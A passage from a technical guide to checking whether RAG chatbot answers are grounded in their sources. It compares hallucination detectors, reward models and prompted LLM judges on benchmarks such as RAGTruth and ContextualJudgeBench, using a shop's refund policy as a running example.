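Splitting sentences into smaller claims does little to improve verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting each sentence into its two to four facts. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points with GPT-4 as the checker and fell by 1.4 points with the best MiniCheck model, while the cost rose two- to fourfold. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also reports that the way claims are split affects verdicts but doesn't consistently improve them. Checking whole sentences is a good default, and finer splitting is worthwhile only when a later repair step depends on identifying exactly which fact is wrong.

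### Four designs

| Design | What it reads | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment checker | A document and a sentence | Pairs labelled supported or unsupported | A score for the sentence |
| Word-level detector | Context, question and answer | Answers with the unsupported words marked | The unsupported stretches of text |
| Probe | Another model's internal states as it processes the answer | Answers labelled grounded or not | Usually one score for the whole answer |
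| Context removal | The answer's probability with and without the context | Nothing, though setting a threshold takes labelled answers | A score for each sentence and a likely source passage |

**Entailment checkers** estimate whether a document supports a statement. To train MiniCheck, its developers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then a document containing them. Removing one sentence of a pair gave a very similar document that no longer supported the fact. They combined 14,000 examples made with this method and a related one with 21,000 existing entailment examples. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% accuracy across ten datasets, weighting supported and unsupported claims equally. GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, but running it on the 13,000 test claims cost $107, while running MiniCheck cost $0.24.

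MiniCheck doesn't take the question as input, and it assumes that a single document can support each sentence. "Unopened headphones get a refund, but opened ones only an exchange" needs support from two passages of the shop's policy, so it could fail when checked against each one separately. Joining the passages before the check fixes this. The score also doesn't distinguish a sentence that the document contradicts from one that it doesn't mention.

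**Word-level detectors** label each word, or piece of a word, in the answer as supported or unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) processes the context, question and answer together, which may help it identify what "them" refers to. It joins neighbouring words into one highlighted stretch if each has a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported. The larger of its two versions has 396 million parameters. LettuceDetect doesn't return the passage that contradicts the highlighted text, and it can't highlight something the answer left out.

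**Probes** use the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) runs the context, question and finished answer through a separate model, the observer, which generates no text. It averages the observer's internal states at a middle layer over the words of the answer, and logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns that average into a probability that the answer is unsupported. This works even if the chatbot's own model is available only through a company's servers. However, the probe doesn't show which part of the answer is unsupported, and it works only with the observer it was fitted to. Even loading that observer at a different numerical precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

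*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) measures how far the internal states of the model that wrote the answer lie from a representation of the evidence. This adds only 0.77 milliseconds but requires access to that model's internals. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares a separate model's internal states with and without the documents, and trains a classifier to score each word from the differences.

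**Context-removal methods** make the same comparison using probabilities alone. Bouke has a language model calculate how probable each sentence of the answer is, given the context and then given no context:

gap = average over the sentence's words of (log probability with the context − log probability without it)

If the policy raises the typical probability of a word in "You can exchange them within 14 days" from 0.1 to 0.6, the gap is log 6, or about 1.8. If it raises the words of "We'll email you a prepaid label" only from 0.20 to 0.22, the gap is about 0.1, and the method flags the sentence. Removing one passage at a time also shows which passage matters most to a sentence. Three annotators checked that passage for 120 grounded sentences and found that it fully or partly supported 82.5% of them.

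A large gap shows that the context influenced the probability, but not that the context supports the sentence. The shop's policy contains the words "30 days" and "refund", so it also raises the probability of the false promise of a 30-day refund. A true sentence can have a small gap if the model already gives it a high probability without the context. If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect.

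In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) match the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer to the evidence, then remove the strongest passage and repeat the match. They treat a match that disappears as fragile. This could penalise the shop's 14-day rule, which is true but appears in only one passage.

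### RAGTruth and its missing labels

These detectors are commonly tested on RAGTruth, the collection of marked answers used in the repair experiment. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models answer everyday questions from retrieved passages, describe businesses from structured data and summarise news. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported text in each of the 17,790 responses. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any unsupported text, and a third review settled large differences. True statements count as unsupported if the source doesn't mention them, which suits a test of groundedness.

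However, the annotators missed many errors. When others rechecked 408 of the test responses to make a version called RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then rechecked nearly the whole test set. They used a language model to find 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original ones, and two of the researchers reviewed each response. They found errors in 676 responses that originally had none marked. For example, one response gave the number of people affected by an illness as "100 passengers and 5 crew", but the source gave it as 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total.

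These corrections make the detectors look worse. Kovács and Recski reported that LettuceDetect caught 78% of the faulty answers, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 55% on the relabelled test set. The new labels may somewhat favour checkers based on language models, since a language model chose which labels to review.

### Results on the same 2,700 responses

Rathmayr and colleagues tested several methods on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, using the original labels. The table gives each method's F1 score at a threshold of 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that are flagged.

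| Method | AUROC | F1 | Milliseconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 (older hardware) |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 (separate machine) |
| LettuceDetect, base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 |
| 14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect, large | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 |

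The probes rank answers best, but the large LettuceDetect has a higher F1 at the default threshold, so it is the better choice for teams that can't tune their own threshold. Averaging the two models' scores works better than using either model alone. However, about 0.016 of the combined F1 comes from a weighting chosen on the test answers, and in a separate timing test, running both models at once took a third longer than estimated by the method used for the table.

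The first two rows understate what those methods can do. MiniCheck was trained to check single sentences, but here it judged the whole response at once. Bouke scored individual sentences from a different RAGTruth sample and measured an AUROC of 0.831 for MiniCheck with the full context and 0.853 for a 14B model used as a judge. The Qwen2.5 3B row reflects a small model and a single untuned prompt. Even so, comparing it with the 3B probe, which uses the same model, shows that the model's internal states contain information about support that is missing from its stated verdict.

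Bouke also compared how much computation the methods need. The context-removal method that needed the least used about 429 billion operations per sentence and scored 0.717. MiniCheck used 717 billion and scored 0.831, and the judge used 20,376 billion and scored 0.853. Context removal is therefore hard to recommend where MiniCheck works, because MiniCheck is much more accurate and needs less than twice the computation.

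Several other published figures look comparable with the table but aren't:

- LatentAudit's AUROC of 0.942 comes from a medical question set in which the researchers made the faulty cases by swapping in contradictory contexts. Those are probably easier to catch than natural errors. Its 0.77 milliseconds also excludes running the language model, which the probe times include.
- Earlier probes reached 0.80 to 0.86 on RAGTruth, but on answers from one model at a time. Pooling six models makes the task easier, because some of them make far more errors than others. The combined method's 0.924 falls to 0.896 when averaged over the six models separately.
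- Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, report an F1 of 0.818 for a newer LettuceDetect with 2 billion parameters, next to a published 0.839 for a system called RAG-HAT. They warn that their table mixes their own results with other people's and isn't a leaderboard.

A good F1 on RAGTruth may not carry over to a newer chatbot either, because the six models that wrote its responses all date from 2023. About 35% of the test responses are faulty, but the rate is only 9.3% for GPT-4 and 10.2% for GPT-3.5. On these two models' responses, the 14B probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 and the combined method's to 0.56–0.58. RAGTruth also contains no dialogue, and on dialogue from another test set the probes' AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.80. A shop should therefore set its threshold using labelled conversations from its own chatbot.

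### Long documents

The longest RAGTruth input has 2,632 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a contract often has 15,000 to 30,000. Many detectors accept about 8,000 tokens and cut off the rest, so they miss a termination clause near the end of a contract, even though the answer may depend on it.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, extended a word-level detector to 32,000 tokens for a production system. They tested it on 337 responses about documents that averaged about 17,500 tokens. The extended detector caught 55% of the errors, compared with 6% for an 8,000-token detector that had to truncate 95% of the cases. However, the extended detector's F1 of 0.50 implies that slightly more than half of its flags were false alarms.

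A model with a longer input limit may still use distant text poorly. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues' extended model reliably used evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away but did poorly beyond 4,000. The model scored lower than LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's short documents, with an F1 of 0.77 compared with 0.79 for whole answers, and 0.53 compared with 0.62 for individual words.

For the long-document test, Liu and colleagues prompted a language model to insert errors into half of the responses and labelled them automatically. Real errors, such as overlooking an exception 40 pages after the rule, may be harder to catch, so 55% could overstate performance on them.

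Reading everything takes longer, but the delay is small for a live service. When processing several documents together, the full model took about 11 milliseconds per document at 8,000 tokens and 63 milliseconds at 24,000. Liu and colleagues reduced this time by adding small classifiers partway through the model so that it can stop early. Stopping after 16 of its 22 layers cut the 63 milliseconds to 47 and kept 97% of the F1 score on a validation set. Stopping after 11 layers doubled the speed but kept only 85%. For most services, saving 16 milliseconds won't be worth any loss of accuracy, but it might be for a company checking millions of contracts.

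### Checking claims locally, then globally

Another way to handle long contexts is to check each claim against short sections first and then against the whole. Yu, Zhang and colleagues do this with a general language model, GPT-4o mini, so their method costs more than a small detector. It works as follows:

1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that can stand alone.
2. Software divides the context into overlapping sections of 25 sentences, and the model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent in each section.
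3. Software merges the labels. Any contradiction makes the claim contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting section is enough to make it supported.
4. The model checks the claim again against the full context. If a section supported or contradicted the claim, the model gets that section as a hint about where to look.
5. The answer passes only if the context supports every claim.

Suppose the shop's policy is long, and "Refunds within 30 days" ends up in a different section from its heading, "Unopened goods". The correct claim "You can't return opened headphones for a refund" then seems to contradict the section with the refund rule. The full-context check includes the heading, so it can reverse the verdict.

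The full-context check raised the share of faulty answers caught on RAGTruth++ from 66% to 72%, and F1 from 0.740 to 0.776. It left F1 unchanged at 0.845 on the larger relabelled set, because it caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Asking the same model to mark the errors in one pass gave an F1 of 0.727 on RAGTruth++, so the extra steps improve pass-or-reject decisions only slightly. They help much more with finding the faulty text, raising F1 from 0.08 to 0.40. The whole procedure costs about one cent per answer.

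### When a detector is enough

A detector is enough when the only thing left to check is whether the context supports the answer, the evidence is short, and the answers resemble those in the detector's training data. This covers much of what a shop's chatbot does, such as quoting time periods and prices. Having similar training data matters more than having a lot of it. Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses beat probes trained on up to 428,619 question-answer pairs without context, although the two groups of probes also differed in other ways.

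An operator needs a judge when the verdict depends on what the customer asked or on what the answer leaves out, as it does for the wrong abstention and the incomplete "You have 14 days". Judges can also be better at checking support when the evidence is scattered. Bouke measured an AUROC of 0.881 for the 14B judge and 0.788 for MiniCheck on meeting summaries. An operator can use both and have the detector handle the clear cases.

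Code is an exception, because untrained judges do badly on it too. Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on answers from coding assistants and scored how well each located the faulty text. The older LettuceDetect had an F1 of 0.17, and the best judge reached 0.22. The judges often flagged correct new code because it didn't appear in the context. The newer LettuceDetect, trained partly on code, reached 0.60.

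For the headphones question, the shop could run the large LettuceDetect model on every answer and add a judge to check completeness and abstentions. A law firm that works with 20,000-token contracts shouldn't rely on a detector alone to approve an answer, because even the one that read whole documents missed 45% of the planted errors.

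## Choosing a reward model

A detector can reject the false promise of a refund, but it can't choose between "You have 14 days" and the complete answer, because the policy supports both. A shop that generates several drafts for each question can use a reward model to rank them. But developers have mostly built these models to help train general chatbots, and a model that ranks chat replies very well can rank answers drawn from documents very poorly.

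### Training on pairs

A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of predicting the next word. It takes the question, the context and one answer as input, and scores the answer. It learns from preference pairs, which each contain a better and a worse answer to the same question.

The usual training formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

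P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of better answer − score of worse answer))

loss = −log P

Suppose the model initially scores the complete headphones answer 1.2 and the false promise of a 30-day refund 2.0. The gap is −0.8, so P is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. To reduce the loss, training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the scores reach 2.3 and 0.8, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The strength of the adjustment is 1 − P, which falls from 0.69 to 0.18, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

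If the better answers in the training pairs also tend to be friendlier or longer, the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding friendliness or length.

### Scores and written comparisons

Some reward models compare two answers and write which is better, sometimes with an explanation. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) introduces FARE, a family of evaluators that write their verdicts, with versions of 8 and 20 billion parameters.

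When there are many drafts, comparing them in pairs takes more computation than scoring each one separately. Scoring eight drafts takes eight runs of the model, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if you run each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament cuts the 56 runs to 14, still using both orders.

A small scoring model is a strong choice for ranking general chat replies. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested one, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, against Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size that compared the answers directly. Swapping the order of the answers changed 21.9% of Qwen3-8B's decisions but only 0.2% of Skywork's. Skywork was also more accurate on all five sets of general preference questions, at 76–98% compared with 61–78%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, reached 62–87%.

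### Turning a ranking into a pass mark

The training formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing in training fixes what a score of 0 or 2 means, or makes it mean the same thing for different questions. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give scores like these:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Returning opened headphones | 2.3 | 0.8 |
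| Length of a speaker's warranty | −0.4 | −1.9 |

No single pass mark works here, because any mark low enough to pass the good warranty answer also passes the false refund answer. Nandakishore left the reward model out of a test that required a verdict on each answer by itself, on the grounds that the model doesn't give calibrated verdicts on single answers.

To set a pass mark, the shop needs people to label a few hundred answers to different questions as acceptable or not. It can then calculate the share of acceptable answers at each score. If that share rises steadily with the score, the shop can choose a pass mark that gives a tolerable false-accept rate. If it barely rises, the reward model may still be useful for ranking drafts, but the shop shouldn't use it to decide which answers to withhold.

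Calibration can correct a model's overconfidence, but it can't make an inaccurate model accurate. Nandakishore also tested CLM, which picks among candidate answers and gives a probability for each. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 to 40 percentage points. Dividing its raw scores by a single number, fitted on separate labelled questions, cut the typical gap to 6 points or less. This changed none of its choices, so CLM was still right on only 55% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard general test where guessing gives 50%.

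Another option is to score a stock abstention, such as "Our policy doesn't say", with the same question and context. Subtracting that score from the answer's score should remove the part that depends only on the question. This method works only if the reward model ranks abstentions sensibly, and many reward models don't.

### ContextualJudgeBench

ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu and colleagues released in March 2025, tests this directly. Its 2,000 response pairs are divided into eight splits of about 250, which follow the order of checks described earlier. In two splits, each pair contains an abstention and an attempt to answer. The context contains the answer in one of these splits but not in the other. The remaining six splits cover groundedness, completeness and conciseness, with one split for question answering and one for summaries under each criterion.

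Some pairs come from answers people had already rated. In others, a language model wrote one or both answers. For example, to make an incomplete answer, it dropped some points from a good answer and expanded the rest, which kept the length similar.

A comparing model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times, so random guessing scores 25%. A scoring model scores each answer separately, so order has no effect and random guessing scores 50%.

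In the original study, from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 55.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.9%, and the best model trained specifically as a judge, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%. In 2026, Franzone and colleagues published scores for small open models used as scorers on 373 of the pairs. Before further training, their general models scored 54–62%, where guessing gives 50%. Neither set of results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

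The two scoring rules make it easy to misread the results. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, tested scoring models on the same 2,000 pairs, and a general one called Skywork-Reward 27B got 59.7%. That looks better than o1, but it probably isn't. Whenever swapping the order reverses a verdict, the comparing model is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy in a single order is

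accuracy in both orders + half the share of reversed verdicts

If o1 reversed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs, its average would be about 65%. Reversals on 9% would be enough for it to overtake Skywork. Xu and colleagues measured six strong judges, including o1, and found reversals on at least 12% of pairs at every combination of context and answer length they tested.

The table shows the overall score and the five question-answering splits. RAGferee is the family of models that Coman and colleagues trained for RAG.

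| Model | Guessing | Overall | Should answer | Should abstain | Grounded | Complete | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (compares) | 25% | 55.3% | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| SFRJudge 70B (compares) | 25% | 51.4% | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (scores) | 50% | 59.4% | 92.8% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 64.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (scores) | 50% | 59.7% | 88.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 64.4% | 43.5% |
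| RAGferee 24B (scores) | 50% | 75.2% | 92.4% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 76.5% |

A judge can make the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. When a verdict counted only if the judge had used the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. The judges mostly used the right criterion for abstention and groundedness, but not for completeness and conciseness.

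### When any answer beats an abstention

The most alarming result in the table is Skywork-Reward 8B's 8.0% accuracy when the context didn't contain the answer. The model scored the correct abstention higher in only 20 of 250 pairs, and an invented answer higher in the other 230. This is far worse than guessing, which shows that the model has learned to penalize abstentions.

The 92.8% beside it is weak evidence of skill, because a rule that always preferred an attempt to an abstention would score 100% when the context contains the answer. That rule would score 0% when the context doesn't contain the answer, for an average of 50%, and Skywork's average over the two splits is 50.4%.

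Length can't explain the failure, because the abstentions in the "should abstain" split average 64 tokens and the invented answers 63. The training data is a more likely cause. Coman and colleagues point out that general preference data contains little that teaches a model when to decline. The clearest evidence comes from another Skywork model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to compare answers. Under the same rules, the original Llama picked the correct abstention in 43.2% of pairs and the Skywork model in 12.0%.

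If a shop sends customers the highest-scoring draft, a reward model that scores invented answers above abstentions is worse than no reward model. Suppose a customer asks about returning opened speakers, and the retrieved passages don't cover them. Seven of the chatbot's eight drafts abstain, and one contains an invented 14-day exchange policy. A shop that picked a draft at random would send the invented policy one time in eight, while a shop that used a model like Skywork-Reward 8B would probably send it every time.

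Scoring 97.6% on RewardBench doesn't show that Skywork's newer V2 model can judge answers based on retrieved documents, because RewardBench doesn't include any. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models were already scoring above 90% on general tests when older models were failing at retrieval-augmented generation.

### 4,000 pairs about documents

Coman and colleagues fixed most of this with a small dataset. They started from MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search queries, each with ten short passages and labels showing which ones contribute to the answer.

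1. They dropped the queries already marked as having no answer, because those are too easy to recognise.
2. They looked up the full document behind each passage. If they couldn't find the document for a contributing passage, they treated the question as unanswerable. The remaining passages were often on topic, which makes these cases hard.
3. They sampled 50,000 questions, 5,000 of them unanswerable, balancing topic, difficulty, popularity and how quickly the facts change.
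4. Seven families of open models answered the questions, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled each answer for relevance, factual support and whether it abstained properly.
5. For answerable questions, the better answer in a pair had to be relevant and supported, and the worse one failed on one of those counts. For unanswerable questions, a correct abstention beat an attempt.

This produced 5,000 pairs, 4,000 of which were used for training. About a tenth of the pairs concern unanswerable questions, so roughly 400 training examples were enough to raise accuracy on the "should abstain" split to 81.6%. The 24-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% overall, compared with 59.7% for the best general scoring model. Model size mattered less than the data, since the 7-billion-parameter version reached 70.0%. Training on 1,000 of the pairs was enough to achieve a higher raw score than every earlier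 model.

On completeness, RAGferee 24B did about as well as Skywork for question answering (65.6% compared with 64.4%) and worse than Skywork-Reward 8B for summaries (65.3% compared with 72.9%). This is to be expected, because nothing in the pairing rule rewards the more complete of two supported answers. A shop that cares whether customers learn that they won't get a refund would have to add pairs in which the more complete answer is preferred.

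When Coman and colleagues trained the 24B model without the retrieved documents, its score fell to 56.9%, about the same as the general models. They also chose the preference pairs without using the factual-support label, so the drop reflects both changes. Still, it suggests that more preference data won't help much if the model can't check an answer against its source.

They also trained comparing versions on the same pairs. The 24B one scored 50.4% under the stricter rule. Even if all its misses were reversals, its average accuracy would be 75.2%, the same as the scoring version's, so the scoring version is very likely better. However, the comparing version had to name the winner without reasoning first, and reasoning might help it.

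### A benchmark that gives the opposite ranking

RAG-RewardBench, from December 2024, is the older test of reward models for RAG. Jin and colleagues collected 1,485 pairs of answers covering general helpfulness and harmlessness, questions that require several documents, precise citations or abstention, and questions whose documents contradict each other. Four commercial models rated the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 300 pairs. The best of the 45 reward models, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 78.3%. Models that compare two answers are scored on the average over both orders, so guessing scores 50% for every model.

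On this benchmark, Coman and colleagues measured 67–74% for four general scoring models and only 59–63% for their own RAGferee models. When they removed the documents from the test, the general models lost only 3 to 5 points and the RAGferee models gained 3 to 8. They conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a test of whether answers match documents shouldn't let a model score 70% without the documents. The RAGferee models' gain is harder to interpret. The documents in the benchmark may be unhelpful, or the models may perform poorly on documents unlike those in their training data.

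Scores on the two benchmarks differ most on abstention, where Skywork-Reward 8B gets 70.5% in RAG-RewardBench and 8.0% in ContextualJudgeBench. RAG-RewardBench selects pairs of answers by the difference in their ratings and doesn't deliberately match an abstention with an invented answer, so some pairs may contain two attempts or two abstentions. The ContextualJudgeBench figure is more relevant to the shop's purpose.

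However, RAG-RewardBench does predict how well a reward model picks answers to questions that need several documents. Jin and colleagues had seven reward models choose the best of 32 answers to such questions. The models that scored higher on that part of the benchmark also improved the chosen answers more, with an average correlation of 0.80. A team whose documents nearly always contain the answer could reasonably give this benchmark some weight.

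### Law, and the problem of length

LegalRewardBench applies a similar method to law. Franzone and colleagues began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and gave each question six contexts of ten passages. Three contexts contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors and excluded every passage from the same part of the source book as the answer. They picked distractors at random, by keyword search or by similarity of meaning.

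Four open models wrote 2,400 answers, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled them. Comparing the answers within each context and discarding ties left 1,220 pairs. In 957 of these, one answer attempts the question and the other abstains. Completeness determines the better answer in only 38 pairs, so the benchmark is a weak test of how well a reward model judges completeness.

A model supplied the labels, as with RAGferee. Franzone and colleagues checked theirs against three other models, which kept the order of 91.7% of the pairs and reversed only 1.2%. Agreement on groundedness was weaker (kappa 0.38), partly because most answers were fully supported, which made chance agreement high. No lawyer checked the labels, and Coman and colleagues didn't compare theirs with human judgements either. If the labelling models all miss the same kinds of error, the reward models may well miss them too.

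Abstentions in the pairs were also much shorter than attempts to answer, averaging 12 tokens against 104 when abstaining was right, and 11 against 94 when answering was right. This is a problem because Franzone and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The model scores an answer by summing the log probabilities of its tokens, rather than producing a separate score, and each token can only lower that sum.

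Suppose a 12-token abstention has a typical probability of 0.5 per token and a 100-token answer has 0.8. Their summed log probabilities are −8.3 and −22.3, so the abstention scores higher even though its tokens are less likely. Averaging over tokens gives −0.69 and −0.22, so the longer answer scores higher. Franzone and colleagues used the average for their legal test but kept the sum for ContextualJudgeBench.

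Scoring by sums helps explain why their untrained models did so well on conciseness there (79–92% for question answering), since the better answers in those pairs average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281. Models that compare answers often prefer the longer one, which is probably why o1 scored 15.3%, below chance. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model judges relevance. Franzone and colleagues also attribute poor completeness scores to the preference for short answers, but the complete answers in the question-answering split are slightly shorter on average, so something else must contribute. A well-trained scoring model can largely avoid the bias toward longer answers, at least in general chat. Nandakishore found that when the better answer was shorter, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B chose the longer one only 8% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B.

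To balance the lengths, Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite the short answers, expanding correct abstentions to two or three sentences and replacing wrong abstentions with confident answers written from general knowledge. On the legal test, Ministral-8B, a small open model, scored 59.3% before training, 66.0% after training on the general and original legal pairs, and 84.9% when the legal pairs were balanced.

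Much of that gain may not carry over to real answers. One model rewrote both the training and test pairs, using the same prompts, so the trained model could have learned to recognise the rewrites. The rewriting also replaced wrong abstentions with ungrounded answers, which are a different fault. Balancing didn't help on ContextualJudgeBench, whose pairs had not been rewritten. The model scored 73.7% there when trained on the original legal pairs and 72.7% when trained on the balanced ones. Training on contextual pairs did help, since Ministral-8B began at 56.8% and its score on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 78%.

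Some of what Ministral-8B learned also carried over to US law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it got all of the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions right. Weighting the two kinds of question equally, accuracy rose from 50% to 67%, so the model did get better at telling them apart. On 117 bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. A law firm elsewhere would therefore need to test a model trained on Victorian criminal law before relying on it.

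### A selection procedure

A shop or firm could choose a reward model as follows:

1. Decide whether you need a ranking at all. If the chatbot writes only one answer, a detector or an LLM judge is simpler.
2. Shortlist models by their results on RAG pairs, and look at unanswerable questions separately. Drop any scoring model below 50% there, however good its overall score. The RAGferee models are a sensible starting point, and Coman and colleagues have released them along with the training data.
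3. Build a test from your own questions and documents, with people choosing the better answer in each pair. Include at least 100 unanswerable questions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points if the model gets 80% right. To make them, remove the passage that holds the answer but keep similar passages. Random passages are too easy. In Franzone and colleagues' data, the answering models correctly abstained 95% of the time with random passages, but only 74% of the time when a search had picked them.
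4. Check for length bias. For each kind of fault, include pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and compare the model's accuracy on the two. Leave abstentions at the length your chatbot actually writes them.
5. Run the test again without the documents. If accuracy hardly drops, the model is ranking style, or your pairs don't depend on the documents. Either way the first result tells you little about groundedness.
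6. Have the model choose among real sets of drafts, and have people grade the chosen answers alongside randomly chosen ones. Good accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee a good winner, because one overrated draft can still come top.
7. If the score will also decide whether to withhold an answer, set the pass mark on labelled answers that you didn't use to choose the model.

If no model passes, training one is realistic, since RAGferee improved a lot with 1,000 training pairs. The pairs should include examples of the faults that matter most to the operator, such as failing to mention that there is no refund.

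The test needs repeating whenever the answering model or the mix of questions changes, because a reward model that ranked the old answers well may not rank the new ones correctly. A new answering model may make subtler mistakes, for example, or abstain in longer, more apologetic sentences. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for judges trained on particular data.

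## Choosing a prompted LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no training, but its accuracy depends heavily on how you set it up. You choose whether it grades one answer or compares two, how many criteria it checks per call, whether it gets a reference answer, whether it reasons before giving a verdict, and how much of the context it reads.

### One answer or two

A chatbot that writes one answer per question needs a judge that grades single answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also points to single-answer scoring for uses that need an absolute judgement, such as grading against a rubric. A judge can compare answers only when the system writes several drafts, and even then style can easily sway its choice.

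In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chat answers, then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. On pairs built to be equally good, the judges declared a tie 2–7% of the time when comparing directly, while separate scores were identical 85–93% of the time.

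The flip rates measure how much style affects the verdicts, but not how often the verdicts were right. A scale that gives most answers the same score can't separate close drafts. A sensible compromise is to grade every draft separately and compare drafts with each other only when they tie.

### One criterion or the whole rubric

Checking five criteria separately takes five calls. Scoring several criteria in one call is cheaper. In Elastic's *Who grades the grader?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the question, a reference answer, the chatbot's answer and four passages in a single call, and returns three scores.

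*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that shows how well judges check single criteria and how much less reliable they are when criteria are batched. Each of its 2,458 cases contains an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of these, 1,615 come from deep research, where a system searches many sources and writes a long report, and 843 from agentic coding, where a system works through a programming task step by step. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest.

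The deep-research cases are closer to RAG, but the judge gets only the question and the answer, not the sources. It checks whether the answer contains what the criterion requires. For the shop, that would be a completeness check such as "The answer tells the customer there is no refund".

The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50%. The middle four columns split the deep-research score by type of criterion.

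| Judge | Deep research | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | 95% | 90% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 95% | 93% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 92% | 91% | 84% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 50% | 51% | 53% | 52% | 62% |

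The human labellers averaged 94.5% on deep research and 90.5% on coding. These figures are slightly too high because the final labels were based on the labellers' own answers. The best judge therefore did about as well as a careful person on deep research. Coding was harder, probably because its records average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports. The hardest coding criteria were those about tool use and project rules.

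These scores are probably higher than a shop would get with its own rubric, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check. Errors also add up across criteria, as a detector's false alarms do across sentences. If the errors are independent, a judge that is right on 92% of criteria grades all five criteria in a rubric correctly only 66% of the time.

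The frontier models mostly made two kinds of error. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence, as if "You can exchange them within 14 days" told the customer there was no refund. At other times it added a requirement, for example by failing an answer that didn't explain why there was no refund. On deep research, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to accept too much, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be strict. On coding, however, GPT-5.4 was the strict one.

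Telling a judge to be strict, as Elastic's prompt does, is not a safe default. When Peng and colleagues added an instruction to be strict, four of six judges got 2.5 to 4 points worse on deep research, and the other two improved by a point or less.

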